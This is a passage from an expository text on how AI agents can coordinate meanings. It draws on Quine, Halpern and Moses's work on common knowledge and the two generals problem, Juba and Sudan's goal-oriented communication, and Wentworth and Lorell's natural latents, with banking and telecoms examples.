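The stronger claim is mostly not a problem for agents. The two translations of "gavagai" predict the same answer to every question, so a person who relied on either would never be surprised. The same holds for agents only if the questions cover everything they will do with the word. Suppose a customer pays an invoice in three instalments. Two agents may both confirm that the file contains a payment, although one counts a single payment and the other counts three. Asking how many payments there are would reveal the difference, so the test should ask that if the agents will need to count payments.

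The weaker claim matters more in practice, and the best reply to it is that agents can cooperate without identifying a single extension. They need only a low rate of conflict on a stated range of cases, just as people need to understand each other only well enough for current purposes. The bank can put an upper bound on that rate by testing a random sample of payments. This leaves an enormous number of extensions possible but limits the harm that the differences between them can do.

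The bound applies only to the range from which the bank drew the sample, so a sample from December provides no evidence about a rule that changes in January. Quine's argument is a reason for agents to negotiate a range of cases and an acceptable error rate instead of trying to prove that their meanings are identical.

### Confirming an agreement over an unreliable channel

Agents that agree on a definition also need to know that they agree. Suppose the policy agent writes, "From midnight, 'high-risk' means at least two recorded concerns." If the message gets lost, only the policy agent will change its usage. The execution agent can reply "Understood", but that reply may get lost too, so the execution agent can't be sure the policy agent knows it has agreed.

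Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give the introduction of a new communication convention in a computer network as an example of this problem. They write Eφ if everyone in a group knows a fact φ, and E²φ if everyone also knows that everyone knows it. A fact is *common knowledge* if this holds at every level:

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ, and so on without end

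The levels can affect what people are able to work out. Suppose two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But neither knows that the other knows this, because each thinks her own forehead might be clean, in which case the other would see no mud. Their father then makes it common knowledge by announcing it, and asks whether either can prove that she is muddy herself. Both say no. Each now reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have said yes, so both answer yes when he asks again.

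Messages that may fail to arrive cannot replace such a public announcement. Halpern and Moses show this with a well-known puzzle about two generals camped on opposite hills. The generals will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. Neither will attack without being certain that the other will too. They have no prior plan and can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

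The first general sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the message arrives. The first general doesn't know this, so the second sends a confirmation. Now the second doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and so on. Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough:

1. If no message arrives, the second general has not heard of the plan, so they can't attack together.
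2. Suppose that *k* delivered messages are never enough, but that *k* + 1 would be. The general who sends the last of these attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The two always attack together, so the other general must attack even if it did not arrive. The last message therefore makes no difference, and *k* messages would have been enough. This contradicts the assumption, so *k* + 1 messages are not enough either.

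Step 1 covers the case of zero messages, and step 2 extends the result to any number of messages. The generals can therefore never attack, even if every message arrives.

Halpern and Moses also prove, more generally, that if messages can fail to arrive, the only facts that can become common knowledge are those that would have become common knowledge without any messages. Guaranteed delivery is not enough if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either immediately or after exactly one second. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver knows, and each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second. Common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so the agents never reach it.

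The best reply is that agents rarely need certainty. Halpern and Moses point out that the generals could ensure that if one attacks, the other very probably will, provided that messages are likely enough to arrive. Suppose the bank's network loses one message in ten, independently of the others. The policy agent sends *n* copies of its notice before midnight and then changes its usage whatever happens. The execution agent changes if it receives at least one copy. They end up with different definitions only if the network loses every copy:

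probability of a mismatch = 0.1ⁿ

The chance of losing every copy is one in 1,000 with three copies and one in a million with six. These figures assume that the losses are independent, but a single outage that lasted until midnight would destroy all six copies. Confirmations are still useful because if the policy agent receives none, it can suspect an outage and alert someone.

The bank could also avoid the need for a simultaneous change by having the policy agent attach a version number to each use of the term, as in "high-risk, version 2". The execution agent would apply the definition with that number, or return an error if it had never received that version. Zhang and colleagues' semantic profiles, in which each message includes the ontology's version, would allow this.

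Another solution is to give the agents the definition before they start. Halpern and Moses observe that a group can have common knowledge because all its members arrived with the same information, as licensed drivers do about what a red traffic light means. If an operator always puts the same definition into every agent's instructions, and the agents know this, they don't have to confirm it with each other.

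All these arguments assume that an agent understands a message once it arrives. The two generals, for example, never disagree about when dawn is. Even with a perfect channel and common knowledge that they had adopted "at least two recorded concerns", the bank's agents could still apply "concern" to different things.

### Reaching a goal without a shared language

The generals have a common language but an unreliable channel. The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan studied the opposite problem, in which messages always arrive but neither side knows the other's language. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Universal Semantic Communication I*, began with a computer that wants a more powerful one to solve a problem for it. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, extended the theory to other purposes, and Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented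 Communication*, gave it a more general form. The theory uses three main concepts:

- A *goal* is a condition that an imaginary referee, who can watch the environment as well as the conversation, would judge as achieved or not. If a computer wants to print a picture, its goal is for the picture to come out correctly.
- A partner is *helpful* for a goal if some agent could achieve the goal with that partner. In Juba and Sudan's definition, this must be possible whatever state the partner is in at the start.
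- *Sensing* is the agent's own ability to tell whether it is making progress. The agent can't ask the referee, so it has to estimate the referee's verdict from what it can observe, such as the printed page.

Sensing must be sound, meaning it can't keep indicating progress when there is none. It must also indicate progress when the agent is using a method that works. Goldreich and colleagues prove that an agent with this kind of sensing can achieve its goal with any helpful partner, even if it doesn't know which partner it has.

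The agent does this by trial and error. It has a list of possible *interpreters*, which are programs that convert between its own messages and a partner's. It uses the first interpreter until sensing indicates a lack of progress, then moves to the next. Because the partner is helpful, at least one interpreter on the list works. The list may be infinite, but only a finite number of interpreters come before the first one that works. The agent eventually abandons each of these, and once it reaches the working one, it has no reason to change again.

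Sensing is also necessary in many cases. Juba and Sudan prove that an agent can achieve a goal with every helpful partner only if it can verify success at a suitable related goal. In the later theory, this is true of tasks that the agent must finish, where it has to know when to stop, but not of tasks that continue indefinitely. In the original case of the two computers, the need to check answers limits what the weaker computer can gain. It can get and check answers to any problem in PSPACE by questioning its partner. PSPACE is a class of problems that need only moderate memory but may take an enormous amount of time. Juba and Sudan prove that the weaker computer can't get reliable help with problems outside this class.

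The theorem guarantees that the agent achieves its goal, but not that the two agents mean the same thing. Suppose a telecoms company's monitoring agent wants to restore traffic between two sites after a link goes down. The repair agent accepts the commands R1, R2 and R3, which the monitoring agent doesn't understand. The monitoring agent tries R1 and R2 without effect, but after R3 the traffic returns. It concludes that R3 means "repair the link", but R3 actually sends the traffic over a second cable, and the link is still down.

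The monitoring agent's sensing is sound, because its goal was to restore traffic and traffic has returned. If the second cable fails a month later, R3 will stop working and the agent will have to search again. If the company wanted both cables working, it gave the agent the wrong goal.

At the bank, the policy agent has no sound sensing, because nothing indicates that 20 payments are missing. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for the bank until someone adds a check that can detect the missing payments.

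Trial and error can also take far too long. A partner might ignore every message that doesn't begin with a secret password of *k* bits. It still counts as helpful, because an agent that knew the password could work with it. An agent that doesn't know the password has 2ᵏ possibilities to try. Each wrong guess eliminates only one, so on average the agent has to try about half of them. At one guess a second, this takes about six days for a 20-bit password and more than 17,000 years for a 40-bit one.

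No cleverer strategy avoids this, because the agent learns nothing from silence. Goldreich and colleagues accept that trying every interpreter is sometimes the best an agent can do. They intend their method to show what is possible, and they advise against implementing it as it stands.

A real partner usually wants its users to understand it, so an agent can try the most plausible interpretations first. A language model that sees the commands "restart", "reroute" and "test" has a good idea of what each one does. If it ranks the right interpretation fifth, it needs only five attempts. This prior knowledge is probably the main advantage that language models have over the agents in the theory, although an agent that is confident in a wrong idea may rank the right interpretation very low.

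The partner's designers can also make the search easier. Goldreich and colleagues recommend clear feedback about progress above all. They also show that it helps to let the user reset the partner, so that a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one, and to try an interpretation on small cases before using it on large ones. Juba's overview of the theory, *Compatibility among Diversity*, similarly treats sensing as a requirement for devices that have to work with many independently designed partners.

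Even a short search includes some failures, so searching, like other ways of learning from interaction, suits only work in which mistakes do little lasting harm. In printing, for example, a failure spoils a few pages.

### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

An agent that has found a working interpreter may still use quite different concepts from its partner. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be certain that its concepts can be translated into another agent's terms. They represent a concept as a *latent variable*, a quantity that an agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. The temperature of a gas is a latent variable for someone who can measure only the movements of its molecules.

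Suppose agents A and B both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there, but they may explain it with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's variable fully explains the connection between the two parts. They call this condition *mediation*:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

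The first condition is that once an agent knows Λ, observing one part, X₁ or X₂, gives it no further information about the other. The second condition, *redundancy*, is that an agent could work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two separate portions of gas in the same container. We can measure it from either portion alone, so it satisfies the redundancy condition. Once we know the temperature, we can infer almost nothing about the exact positions of the molecules in one portion from those in the other, so it also satisfies the mediation condition.

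Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ_A is a natural latent, B can work it out from Λ_B, whatever mediating variable B uses. This is because X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about Λ_A. In B's model, any information they share must go through Λ_B, so Λ_B must determine Λ_A.

They also prove that no other mediating variable gives A this guarantee. B might use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since X₂ adds nothing about X₁ once X₁ is known. B could then work out Λ_A only if X₁ determines it. B might equally use X₂, so X₂ must determine Λ_A too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

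The translation may work in only one direction. If A uses the temperature of the gas and B uses the temperature plus the position of every molecule in one portion, B can work out A's variable but A can't work out B's. If both agents use natural latents, each can work out the other's.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so it matters how much accuracy an agent loses when they don't. We can again measure the uncertainty in bits. Let ε₁ be the error in the mediation condition for B's variable and ε₂ the error in the redundancy condition for A's. The uncertainty that B still has about A's variable is then at most

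ε₁ + 2ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin that may be biased, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. Agent B describes the coin by its exact bias, and agent A by whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε₁ is zero. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first unless the coin is almost fair, so ε₂ is small, at 0.058 bits. If B knows the bias, it can therefore translate A's variable closely but not perfectly, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remaining.

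The theorem's guarantee is much less robust when the agents' predictions differ. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by the theory's developers, gives a counterexample. A random message of a million bits enters a channel, and a million bits come out. One agent is almost certain that the output is a copy of the input, while the other is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

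The agents' predictions are close by one standard measure. About 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view, which is very little compared with the million bits in the message. Yet their natural latents are completely different. The first agent's is the entire message, because the message explains why the input and output match, while the second agent's is empty, because that agent sees no connection between them. A small difference by this measure can therefore leave a million bits with no translation.

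One commenter on the post replied that the two agents have very different beliefs about the channel, so we should expect their concepts to differ. On this view, the measure is at fault. That seems right for this example, since a single clear test of the channel would normally bring the agents' beliefs into agreement. But it means agents can't take a small average difference in their predictions as evidence that their concepts match.

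The developers have partly repaired the result. They found a way to construct latent variables that stay close when the predictions are close, but the bound weakens as the number of observed variables grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* covers the case of an agent that combines several models of the world. If a variable remains a natural latent however much weight the agent gives to each model, it is also approximately a natural latent in each model.

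When negotiating agents make different predictions, the most likely reason is that they have different information. If the execution agent can't see changes of address, it will predict fraud differently from the policy agent, and the theorem won't apply to their concepts. The agents should therefore exchange the relevant facts before they compare definitions.

Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observations. An exact one exists only if each observation alone determines some shared quantity with certainty, and the two are independent given that quantity. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the first and second halves of a customer's payment history. If a fraudster took over the account during the second half, the first half will look normal, so an agent can't tell from it alone whether the account is fraudulent. "Fraudulent account" therefore fails the redundancy condition.

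Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't identify which word refers to it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents have to find this out themselves. The execution agent at the bank could already count the recorded concerns on a payment, but a proof that the right translation existed would not have shown that "high-risk" referred to that count.
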